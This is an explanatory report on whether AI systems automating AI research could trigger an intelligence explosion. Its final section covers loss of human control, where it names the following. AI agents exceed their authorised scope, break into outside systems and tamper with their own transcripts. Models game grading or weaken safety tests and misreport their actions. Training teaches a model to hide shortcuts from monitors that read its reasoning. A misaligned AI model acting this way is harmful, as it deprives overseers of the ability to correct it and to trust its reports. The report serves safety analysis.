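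He calculates returns of 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, using published estimates of how fast algorithms improve. For capability, he calculates returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22, by combining METR's time horizons with data on how long research tasks take people. The capability calculation requires an assumption about how common very long tasks are, which few people have measured.

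Tadepalli then ran the model many times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from their plausible ranges. Progress accelerated without limit in 49% of the runs. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of them. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together would.

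The 49% figure is less useful than this finding about efficiency because it depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose, and he doesn't treat it as a precise forecast. The model also covers only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out the compute they need for experiments and training.

Other researchers have reached similar estimates. In March 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it about 50% likely that software progress alone would keep accelerating after full automation. They cited Davidson and Thomas Houlden, who adjusted for kinds of progress other than efficiency and estimated r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), the pair guess that a software intelligence explosion has a roughly 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance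 of fitting more than ten years into that time. These numbers agree with Tadepalli's partly because they all rely on the same small set of studies of algorithmic progress, so the agreement adds little confidence.

### The loops that run through chips

Software is one of three loops that Davidson and colleagues describe. In the second, AI systems improve chip technology by doing the research of chip designers such as Nvidia and manufacturers such as TSMC. Better chips run more and better AI systems, which design better chips. In the third, AI systems and robots increase chip production by mining the materials and building and running the factories. Some of the new chips are used to design and control more robots.

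They expect the loops to start in that order and to add to one another. For each loop, they estimated the chance that it could keep progress accelerating and how much more progress it could produce before reaching physical limits. They measure that progress in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra chips.

| Loop | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Chance together with the loops above it | Room for growth in effective compute |
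|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 50% | about 50% | about 10^13-fold |
| Chip technology | about 65% | about 75% | a further 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | about 80% | about 90% | a further 10^5-fold |

The chances rise down the table because the returns look better. Historically, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has produced roughly five doublings in the number of computations a dollar buys. The returns to intellectual work alone must be lower, and they will fall as chips approach physical limits, but Davidson and colleagues still expect more than one doubling. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so the returns start at about 1, and any improvement in robot design raises them. Scarce raw materials would lower the returns, though in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

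These are informed guesses, and they leave out regulation, war and other ways people might interrupt the process. But they show that even if r for software were below 1, progress could speed up when AI took over AI research, slow for some years, and then accelerate again once AI and robots were making the chips.

The room for growth also limits slow acceleration. In Chan and colleagues' central case, software has to improve 512-fold before progress is ten times as fast, a small part of the 10^13. With r at 1.07 and λ at 1, the same speedup would require more than 50 doublings, or an improvement of more than 10^15, so by Davidson and colleagues' estimate software would reach its limit before progress became ten times as fast.

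Cunningham and colleagues add a financial feedback loop, in which more capable AI earns a company more revenue, which the company spends on chips and data that make its AI more capable. They consider it self-evident that this already happens inside AI companies. The loop doesn't require automating research. For now, though, the companies fund more of their spending with money raised on investors' expectations than with revenue.

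### How close are present gains to the threshold?

The equation with r applies when AI already does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, wanted a test that applies before then. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues consider such an acceleration necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion.

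The test is whether one improvement in AI leads to another at least as large. Cunningham and colleagues measure improvement in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that METR also used in its study of Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. They then trace the effects of a one-point gain around the loop.

The better model raises the company's research effort by an unknown percentage, and the extra effort makes algorithms more efficient. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1% more effort eventually brings 1% more efficiency. From the relation between models' scores and their training compute, they estimate that each 1% gain in efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points. For each point on the index to lead to another full point,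 it must therefore raise research effort by about 15% (1 ÷ 0.065 = 15.4).

They compare this with what Anthropic's staff have reported. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its coding agent in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. By spring 2026, the median respondent in Anthropic's staff poll reported a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is 9% a point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Meeting the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

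On this calculation, AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, and the real gain per point may be lower than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures the productivity of researchers, who are only one input to research. The staff were describing their work with Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

But the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average over more than a year wouldn't show. Cunningham and colleagues believe that each point now raises productivity more than the last, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. At 15% a point, productivity doubles every five points. If Anthropic's staff went from twice to four times their old output within the last four of the 16 points, each of those points added 19%, and the company had already crossed the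 threshold. The published data don't rule this out. Cotra's rough estimate that Anthropic's researchers were doing ten days of work per day by November 2026 seems closer to the threshold than the poll result, but that gain covers more points because the company's models had also improved by then.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. They also list estimates of 2.5 times and, for the whole of AI development, ten times. If everything else stays the same, using 2.5 raises the threshold to about 18% and using ten lowers it to about 7%, which is below the 9% they calculated for Anthropic. The disputed pace of efficiency gains, which Tadepalli found to matter most, can therefore reverse the conclusion.

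In a July note (METR, 2026), two of the nine economists call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks they considered, and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues interpret the same work slightly more boldly, writing that the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold.

An acceleration could also stay narrow, because the loop needs only the abilities that AI research uses, and much of that work is easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems could advance quickly at improving algorithms, mathematics and code, but much more slowly at work where success is harder to measure. Research would then accelerate inside the companies before it had much effect on the rest of the economy.

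Better data would narrow these ranges considerably, and the companies have most of it. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not say what the share was. If the share is tiny, Cunningham and colleagues' assumption that research effort triples each year may be about right. If it is large, research effort is growing much faster than they assumed, so the returns are lower and the threshold is further away, unless efficiency gains have sped up to match.

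## What could slow or stop the acceleration?

The simplest model of an intelligence explosion has one input, research labour. Real research also needs chips, data and time, and parts of it may need people for years. Apart from weak returns to research effort, the most serious obstacle is a shortage of compute for experiments, which could prevent a software-driven intelligence explosion. Tasks that AI can't do would cap the speed-up only if their share of the work stopped shrinking. Long training runs and the difficulty of dividing research among millions of agents are more likely to delay or cap the acceleration than to prevent it. A shortage of data would probably confine it to certain fields.

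### Compute for experiments

A new algorithm is of little use until someone tests it, and testing requires chips. If a developer's research workforce grew a thousandfold on the same chips, each researcher would have at most a thousandth as much compute for experiments, and less if the new researchers were AI systems, which also run on chips. Cunningham and colleagues list compute for experiments, for running AI systems and for training new ones as separate possible shortages, and a developer with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them among all three.

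How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experimenting. Researchers with more time can choose their experiments more carefully or find a cheap version of an expensive one. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is 0, labour and compute are like left and right shoes, and extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. If σ is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what has to be true for progress to explode on constant hardware once AI can do everything a human researcher does. In terms of r, the returns to research effort, their conditions are:

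| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion on constant hardware |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r is above 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | r multiplied by labour's share of research is above 1 |
| σ below 1 | new ideas get easier to find as software improves |

When σ is 1, labour's share is the fraction of the research budget spent on researchers rather than compute. At OpenAI, that has been about a third. Multiplying by this share reduces the central estimates of r from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6. Even the top of the 90% interval for language models, 3.21, falls to 1.07, just above the threshold of 1.

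When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, however many AI researchers there are, but that ceiling may be high. If labour and compute start out equally important, unlimited labour could only double research effort with σ at 0.5, but could multiply it by 16 with σ at 0.8. A developer might therefore get a large speed-up before the shortage of chips took effect. After that, progress would slow as ideas became harder to find.

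To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and research compute up to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so a large increase in compute per employee would suggest that the companies could easily use chips in place of people. The estimate was 2.58, which means that compute per employee rose by about 2.6% when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute. On this evidence, a shortage of compute would not prevent an explosion.

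They then changed one assumption to reflect that researchers may need experiments close to the size of the frontier model, because an idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one. The relevant quantity would then be the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute for a frontier training run. This change lowered the estimate of σ to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the case of the left and right shoes.

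The same spending leads to opposite answers because the price of a single computation fell, while training runs grew so fast that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Meanwhile, the companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute. If compute is priced per computation, it took a larger share while getting cheaper, which suggests that it can replace labour. If it is priced per experiment, its share grew even though it was getting more expensive, which suggests that the companies can't do without it. Better algorithms don't remove the problem, because they make experiments and frontier training runs more efficient in the same proportion.

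Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and hardly any data on how much compute went to research. They assumed research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption could badly distort the frontier-experiment estimate, because it makes the number of experiments constant. Once the calculation accounts for training compute, only headcount varies, so a σ near 0 means little more than that headcount did not respond to relative prices.

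The raw-compute estimate rests on better data but is also fragile. Calculating the price of compute differently lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold. Allowing for the size of training runs also changed the result, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

The main reply to the compute objection is that small experiments may predict the results of large ones. Developers already test ideas on small models and extrapolate. If a test at a thousandth of frontier scale is reliable, the compute for one frontier experiment is enough for a thousand tests. However, a fixed factor of a thousand would not change Whitfill and Wu's conclusion for σ below 1, because it raises the ceiling only once. For progress to keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that smaller and smaller experiments were enough.

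Chan and colleagues think that more research could plausibly produce better extrapolations, and that researchers could move to approaches that need less compute or find improvements that need no experiments at all. But they accept that small-scale experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. One example is Anthropic's experiment on supervising strong models with weak ones, where the agents' best methods for small models did not transfer cleanly to models of the size the company sells.

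If experiments do have to grow with frontier models, better software alone could not cause an explosion in AI progress, and the pace would depend on the slower feedback loops that involve chips.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

Suppose that AI makes 90% of research work instant and leaves the other 10% as slow as before. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 10, and no further improvement in the automated part could make it any faster. If AI made 99% of the work instant, research could be at most a hundred times as fast as before. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and it is a strong reason to expect that the remaining slow work will still limit research after most of the work is automated.

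The calculation assumes that research needs its tasks in fixed proportions. In practice, researchers can do more of whatever has become cheap, for instance by running twenty rough experiments when they would once have spent weeks planning one. Tadepalli allows for this in his model of AI research. His formula for the most that a fixed human staff could achieve with unlimited AI labour, compared with what it achieves alone, is:

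maximum speed-up = (1 ÷ human share)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

In this formula, σ measures how well one research task can replace another. With a human share of 10%, the limit is the same ten when σ is 0, about 370 when it is 0.61, his central value, and about 760,000 when it is 0.83, the top of his range. The central value comes from a model of AI's effects on the whole economy, and nobody has measured the equivalent inside an AI company, so the formula gives little idea of where the real limit is. A developer would also need a huge AI workforce to get near the limit. With σ at 0.61, AI labour equivalent to a hundred times the human staff would raise research output about 68-fold.

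More importantly, the 10% may shrink. If the human share fell to 4% and then to 1.6%, the limit under fixed proportions would rise from 10 to 25 and then to about 63. Tadepalli expects roughly this pattern. He estimates that each doubling of METR's time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people, although his inputs allow anything from 30% to 73%. In his model, people always have some tasks left, but research can still accelerate without limit because their share shrinks fast enough. The remaining human tasks were the only thing that prevented an explosion in 7% of his simulations, while slow efficiency gains were the only obstacle in 37%.

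His estimate depends on the assumption that the length of a task determines whether AI can do it. Models still do poorly on open-ended research, so the last tasks left to humans may be those where a longer time horizon helps least.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) ask the same question about a whole economy. In their model, advances in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate do not change this result as long as automation keeps advancing fast enough.

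It is unclear how fast automation must be to sustain the acceleration, or whether it will be that fast. Chan and colleagues call the finding indirect evidence, because nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they will slow research. The simulation also includes sectors other than software, so it doesn't show that software alone could overcome the same obstacle.

People might also deliberately keep some tasks for themselves. A rule like the Beijing red line would require human work in every round of the loop. If the rule required people to really understand each new system, research could go no faster than they could learn how each one works.

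### Data

Language models have learned largely from text on the internet and from examples that human experts wrote. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Experts may also struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are.

In mathematics and coding, reinforcement learning partly makes up for the shortage of text, because the model learns from its own attempts. The supply of data then depends on the supply of problems and chips. Much of AI research suits this method, because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the new version learns faster. But every attempt uses compute, so a developer that relies on this method becomes more dependent on chips.

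The method works less well in fields such as biology, where researchers may have to wait for a living thing to grow and then interpret a noisy result. Ord suspects that even unlimited compute might not let current AI designs succeed at tasks whose results nobody can score cleanly. He adds that the available training data lacks much of the knowledge that people never put into words.

Data shortages are therefore more likely to keep an intelligence explosion narrow than to stop it. They would threaten the loop of AI improving AI only if AI research also came to depend on judgement that AI systems cannot learn from automatic checks.

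### Training time

A frontier training run can take three months or more. If every new generation of AI needed one, there could be at most four generations a year, no matter how many AI researchers were working on them. Progress could still accelerate if each generation brought a larger improvement than the last, but the improvements would have to be very large. Better software now doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. At ten times that pace, efficiency would double about every two weeks, so with three months between generations, each would have to be about a hundred times as efficient as the one before.

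Developers can improve the same model several times through post-training without waiting for a new training run, and better algorithms can shorten training runs. AlphaEvolve, an agent from Google DeepMind that searches for better algorithms, cut the training time of the company's language models by 1%. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much training time will slow progress, and consider it unclear how much these methods can help.

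The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps, one for each round of the loop. Growth can accelerate because the steps get larger or because the generation time, the time each round takes, gets shorter. Ord has proved that larger steps alone can never take growth to infinity by any particular date.

Suppose that every generation takes six months, forever. Ten years bring 20 generations. Each adds a finite improvement, so the total is finite, even if every generation improves on the last by more than all the previous ones put together. Now suppose that the first generation takes six months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The time for all of them, in months, is:

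6 + 4.5 + 3.4 + 2.5 + … = 6 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 24

The eleventh generation takes about ten days and is finished by month 23. Infinitely many more would fit into the last month. Growth could then be infinite even if each generation added only the same small amount.

Generation time also has to shrink quickly enough. If the nth generation took 6/n months (6, 3, 2, 1.5 and so on), the length of each generation would approach zero, but the total time would grow without limit. The number of generations completed by any date would be finite, so growth would never become infinite, however much each generation improved on the last.

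Ord traces the idea of ever-shorter generations to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who described it in 1985. Computing speeds had been doubling about every two years. If AI systems did the research behind those gains, each doubling in speed would make the researchers twice as fast and halve the wait for the next doubling. The waits of two years, one year, half a year and so on would add up to four years. Ord objects that chip progress has needed more and more labour and capital, and that factories can't produce a new generation of chips arbitrarily quickly.

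He thinks it highly unlikely that developers could cut any important generation time to nearly zero. An agent can, within seconds, rewrite the software that gives it tools, but it would soon run out of useful changes if the underlying model stayed the same. Pretraining (the main training run) takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades to develop.

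When generation time has a minimum, a strong feedback loop normally produces growth that is faster than any exponential but stays finite, though such growth looks like an oddity in the continuous equation. Suppose an AI system improves by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third, and so on. It would be about 310 times as good after one year and about 80 million times as good after two, but never infinitely good.

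On some measures, reaching infinity would not be very remarkable. If a model goes from one mistake in a hundred tasks to one in a thousand, and finally to none, its average number of tasks between mistakes becomes infinite, but it has only become perfectly reliable at that kind of task. Ord warns that METR's time horizon works in a similar way.

He finds it quite plausible that as AI takes over research, generation time will fall and progress will accelerate. Once generation time reaches its minimum, progress would continue at a steady exponential rate, much faster than today's. It would then level off near some limit, which might come from the chips, the design of neural networks, the training data or the nature of intelligence itself. In this account, training time caps the pace of progress but doesn't prevent the acceleration, and the cap could still be very high.

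Ord also concludes that nobody can confirm or rule out growth to infinity by measuring returns over a few years, because it depends on the entire future course of the loop. An r above 1 is only limited evidence for an explosion.

### Too many researchers at once

The growth equation also sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times.

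More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Trammell calls the tools and methods for this "parallelization technology", and his examples include Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of agents. He argues that either the number of researchers or this technology limits research, whichever is scarcer. In the past researchers were usually scarcer, but that could change if automation increases their number very quickly.

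He describes three possible outcomes. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard model still holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making progress accelerate indefinitely. An r above 1 would then be necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient.

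Some computations can't start until others have finished, so a developer with more chips can run more experiments side by side, but needs faster chips or better methods to finish any one of them sooner. Coordination is also difficult, because a million AI researchers would have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and agree on which directions to pursue.

AI researchers should find some of this easier than people do. A new copy starts with everything its predecessor knew, and copies can share code and experiment records without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. But copies of the same model tend to share blind spots, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to train teams of AI researchers that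 are more varied than any human team.

More intelligent AI researchers would also speed up research without larger teams. Nobody knows how tight the limits on parallel work are. To find out, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and recording when extra agents start mostly duplicating work.

### Chollet's general objection

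Even if developers overcame all these obstacles, new ones might appear. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in a 2017 essay that this normally happens to systems that improve themselves. He gave the example of science, which produces better instruments and methods for making further discoveries, yet in his view has needed exponentially growing resources just to advance at a steady pace. He also argued that improving a machine alone cannot raise its intelligence indefinitely. People owe most of their ability to solve problems to books, tools and one another, so a better brain in the same surroundings would soon reach its limits.

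The comparison with science is weak in one respect: better AI software enlarges the AI workforce, whereas better science has never automatically produced more scientists, who have to be born and educated. Whether this is enough to sustain the acceleration depends on r, and the history of human science alone can't settle the question.

A steady pace is also hard to define. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Because the rating scale is logarithmic, their odds of beating an opponent of fixed strength have risen exponentially. Someone who says that science advances linearly has to explain why their chosen scale is the right one.

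Chollet's point about surroundings is stronger. Millions of agents in an automated laboratory could read the same papers and build on one another's work, so the laboratory would not be a single brain. But the agents would still depend on the outside world for chips and for any data they could not generate themselves. This version of his objection is already part of the arguments about compute and data, where researchers can at least try to measure that dependence.

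Some of the disagreement is about what intelligence means. According to Ord, Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is the ability to learn a wide variety of skills efficiently. By that definition, a system that gains new skills only from more data and compute is no more intelligent than before. AI systems could therefore become far more capable very quickly without an intelligence explosion in Chollet's sense, and society would still have to deal with what they could do.

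Researchers who take an intelligence explosion seriously generally agree with Chollet that growth would eventually level off. They disagree about how much AI systems would improve before then. Growth can continue through many orders of magnitude before it levels off, and Chollet's argument doesn't include an estimate of how far above today's systems that would happen.

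## Could people lose control of AI systems that build their successors?

People could lose control of AI systems without deciding to give it up. If AI systems do most of the research behind their successors, and people can no longer check that work, a fault in one generation can pass to the next before anyone finds it. Much of this argument assumes only competition and overwork. The worst outcomes also require an AI system that deceives its developers to pursue its own aims, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

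If a model misbehaves today, its developer can go back to an earlier version, retrain the model or pause. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) calls a failure unrecoverable when a misaligned system is capable enough to prevent all three. In the worst case that Chan and colleagues describe, people who lost control of AI would be pushed aside or die out altogether. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks.

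### From delegation to lost control

A company that lets its AI agents work through the night will probably improve its models faster than a rival whose engineers read every change, so the rival will feel competitive pressure to delegate too. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* warns that this pressure may lead companies to hand most of their software research to agents once the agents can do it. Each company may be unwilling to slow down alone, even if all of them would prefer a slower pace.

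People then see a smaller share of the work. Lermen estimates how small, assuming 10,000 agents that each write 1,000 tokens a second:

10^4 × 10^3 = 10^7 tokens a second, or about 10^12 a day

That is a tenth of what Chan and colleagues think OpenAI could already generate. A thousand people reading for 40 hours a week would read about 10^8 words a day, or roughly one ten-thousandth of the agents' output. If the number of agents grows as fast as Lermen expects the world's AI computing capacity to grow, the share they could read will fall to about a millionth by 2030.

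People don't have to read everything an agent writes, since much of it is routine. A random sample is enough to find a common fault. If one transcript in a hundred contains the fault, a sample of 500 is more than 99% likely to include an example. But if an agent has tampered with a single experiment and people read one transcript in 10,000, they have a 1 in 10,000 chance of reading about it. Sampling therefore offers little protection against a rare, deliberate act unless people have some other way of knowing where to look.

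People may also get worse at judging the work they do see. Chan and colleagues expect that as people take less part in AI research, they could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to identify and fix problems. An engineer who has not debugged a training run for a year will find it harder to tell whether an agent has described one correctly. Lermen adds that people who watch a competent machine tend to stop checking it after the first few good results, as researchers have found with other kinds of automation. He expects false alarms to make people complacent too.

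Developers can keep up only if AI systems check the work of other AI systems. Anthropic did this in 2026, when it searched its records for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. A scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, more than any human team could have read, and Claude reviewed them. But an earlier, smaller search that also relied on agents had missed a set of transcripts that included one of the incidents.

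Lermen considers this approach circular because developers need a reliable, aligned AI overseer to check their systems, and building such an AI is the problem they are trying to solve. The approach is only partly circular, because the overseer can be an older, weaker model that people have had longer to study, and it can pass doubtful cases to a person. But it still has to understand the work it checks, which gets harder as the gap between the two models grows. Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and say that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee.

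A misaligned system could do damage in many ways in a laboratory like this. Participants in the 2025 workshop behind *Bare Minimum Mitigations* considered several. The system might write training data that gives its successor the same aims, which Chan and colleagues call "poisoning" the successor's development. It might falsify the results of a safety experiment, or fail to report another model's harmful behaviour. It might also use chips meant for experiments for its own research. The participants thought such damage could be hard to notice and hard to reverse.

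A successor that shared those aims would be more capable than its predecessor and would do more of the work on the next model. After enough rounds, a system might be able to misrepresent its intentions and resist any attempt to retrain or replace it. Lermen thinks an intelligence explosion would make this more likely, because developers would have little time to study one system before a much stronger one arrived.

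### Malice, recklessness and mistakes

These steps make very different demands on the AI systems involved:

| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Companies delegate research to agents | Competition |
| People see less of the work and judge it less well | Too much output, haste or complacency |
| AI systems fail to catch one another's faults | Ordinary error |
| A fault passes to the next generation | Ordinary error, such as a badly written scoring rule |
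| Somebody falsifies safety results or diverts compute | A misaligned system or a rogue employee |
| An AI system prevents people from correcting it | A misaligned and very capable system |

Ordinary errors can do a lot of damage even when nobody intends harm. Suppose an agent writes a scoring rule that accidentally rewards confident answers over correct ones. The next model learns to overstate its results. The company then uses that model to report on its safety experiments, which makes those reports less reliable.

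An agent could reduce oversight by doing what its developers asked. Some researchers are training models to reason in internal numbers instead of words, and Lermen points out that an automated researcher looking for efficiency might adopt this design. The model might cost less to run, but people could no longer read its reasoning.

Still, ordinary errors involve no attempt to avoid detection or repair, so on their own they would probably leave a company with bad AI systems that it could still switch off. But an error could lead to a lasting loss of control if it produced a misaligned system that could defend itself.

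### What agents have done so far

According to Chan and colleagues, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents running security tests inside the company in July 2026 acted outside their authorised scope, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. OpenAI responded by pausing part of its training, adding alignment training and widening its monitoring. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI describes the episode as a "warning shot" and acknowledges that one of its teams had noticed early signs in late May, some of which should have led to an earlier response.

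In September, Anthropic published a more detailed account of what was wrong with the models in its own four incidents. All four happened during security tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation, although a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After studying three of them in depth, it concluded that the models were also at fault, because they tended to discount evidence that real systems were at stake and were reckless, meaning willing to do harm to finish a task.

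Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. In one incident, the model stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the stop may have been luck. When researchers later questioned Claude Mythos 5, the model that worried Anthropic most, it was more willing to admit that it might have done harm if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

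These findings are evidence against the idea that today's models secretly pursue aims of their own. They are less reassuring about AI research, because recklessness can have some of the same effects as sabotage. A developer might ask an agent to get a new model through its safety tests by Friday. If the agent is only trying to finish the task, it may weaken the tests because that is easier than fixing the model. The developer would then have a false safety result, even though the agent had no long-term plot. Whether people notice depends partly on whether the agent reports what it did.

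Many current monitors depend on such reports. They read the reasoning a model writes while it works and flag anything suspicious. Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on its incidents. Those that can block an action as it happens caught the behaviour reliably. A newer kind, which reviews the reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated.

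Training can also make the reasoning less informative, as Google found by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any commercial model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of earning a high score without doing the task as intended. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

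In a comparable run where the scoring process could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Training favoured reasoning that left the shortcuts out, so the model learned to omit them without needing any intention to deceive. At the end of the run with the penalty, the reasoning still revealed nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts, so a monitor that read it would have remained useful. But a developer who counted only the mentions would have thought that the problem was shrinking while it was getting worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

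An automated laboratory could easily repeat this mistake. An agent trying to reduce cheating might add such a penalty, find that mentions of cheating fell, and recommend the method for the next frontier model. That successor would then be harder to monitor, even though the agent was not misaligned.

### The case for optimism

Automation could also help reduce the danger it creates, because AI systems can do research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. In 2023, OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and run it on a vast amount of compute. If a company could run 20 million AI researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimate, 1% of them would make a safety team of 200,000. Anthropic's agents have already done well on one alignment problem, at least with small models.

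Developers can also correct their models from one generation to the next. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced the tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence, even though it never identified a single root cause.

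A rate of 30% is still high, and the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody can be sure how they would behave in a real system. The improvement also depended on finding the fault, and Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed anything so serious.

Anthropic did not discover the earliest of the four incidents, which took place in January 2026, until August. By then, three other models had caused incidents. In the accelerating case that Chan and colleagues calculate, the last six of the nine doublings in software quality take less than seven months, so software would become 64 times as good while a similar fault went unnoticed. Correction between generations works best when generations are far apart, so the record to date may be a poor guide to an intelligence explosion.

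People still do much of AI research, which is somewhat reassuring. In its report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D and says that people remain involved even as AI takes over parts of the work. According to Dragan and Popa, the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit this, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training.

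Developers have also held back models that did badly in tests. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). In tests, the model could overstep what a user had asked for and then misreport its own actions, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

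These would be serious faults in an AI researcher that ran experiments overnight if people knew about them only from its own summary. It is encouraging that OpenAI found the faults and was willing to cancel the launch. But customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions either, so OpenAI also had some commercial reason to cancel. A company that cancels a product can also keep using the model internally, where it could help build its successor.

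OpenAI's response to the July incident is better evidence on this point because it affected development itself. The company paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it ran smaller ones to look for evidence of alignment. It said this had come at significant cost and delayed its research. A company can therefore slow down when it has reason to, but OpenAI did so because its agents had already broken into another company's systems.

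### Is safety work as easy to check as capability work?

The hope that AI will solve the alignment problem depends on people being able to tell good safety research from bad. Lermen thinks they will struggle to do this, and that automation will therefore speed up capabilities research much more than alignment research. Capabilities researchers have clear scores to improve. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the best public models' scores rose from around 20% in 2024 to above 85% by early 2026. Researchers have no comparable score for honesty or willingness to accept correction. They haven't settled what some of these terms should mean, such as how a system should act when two people it answers to give it conflicting instructions.

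Lermen also argues that a model cannot fake high performance. This is too strong, since the shortcuts in Google's training run did that. But people usually discover faked ability when they try to use the result, such as a program that doesn't work. A system that behaves well only when it expects a test can look aligned for a long time.

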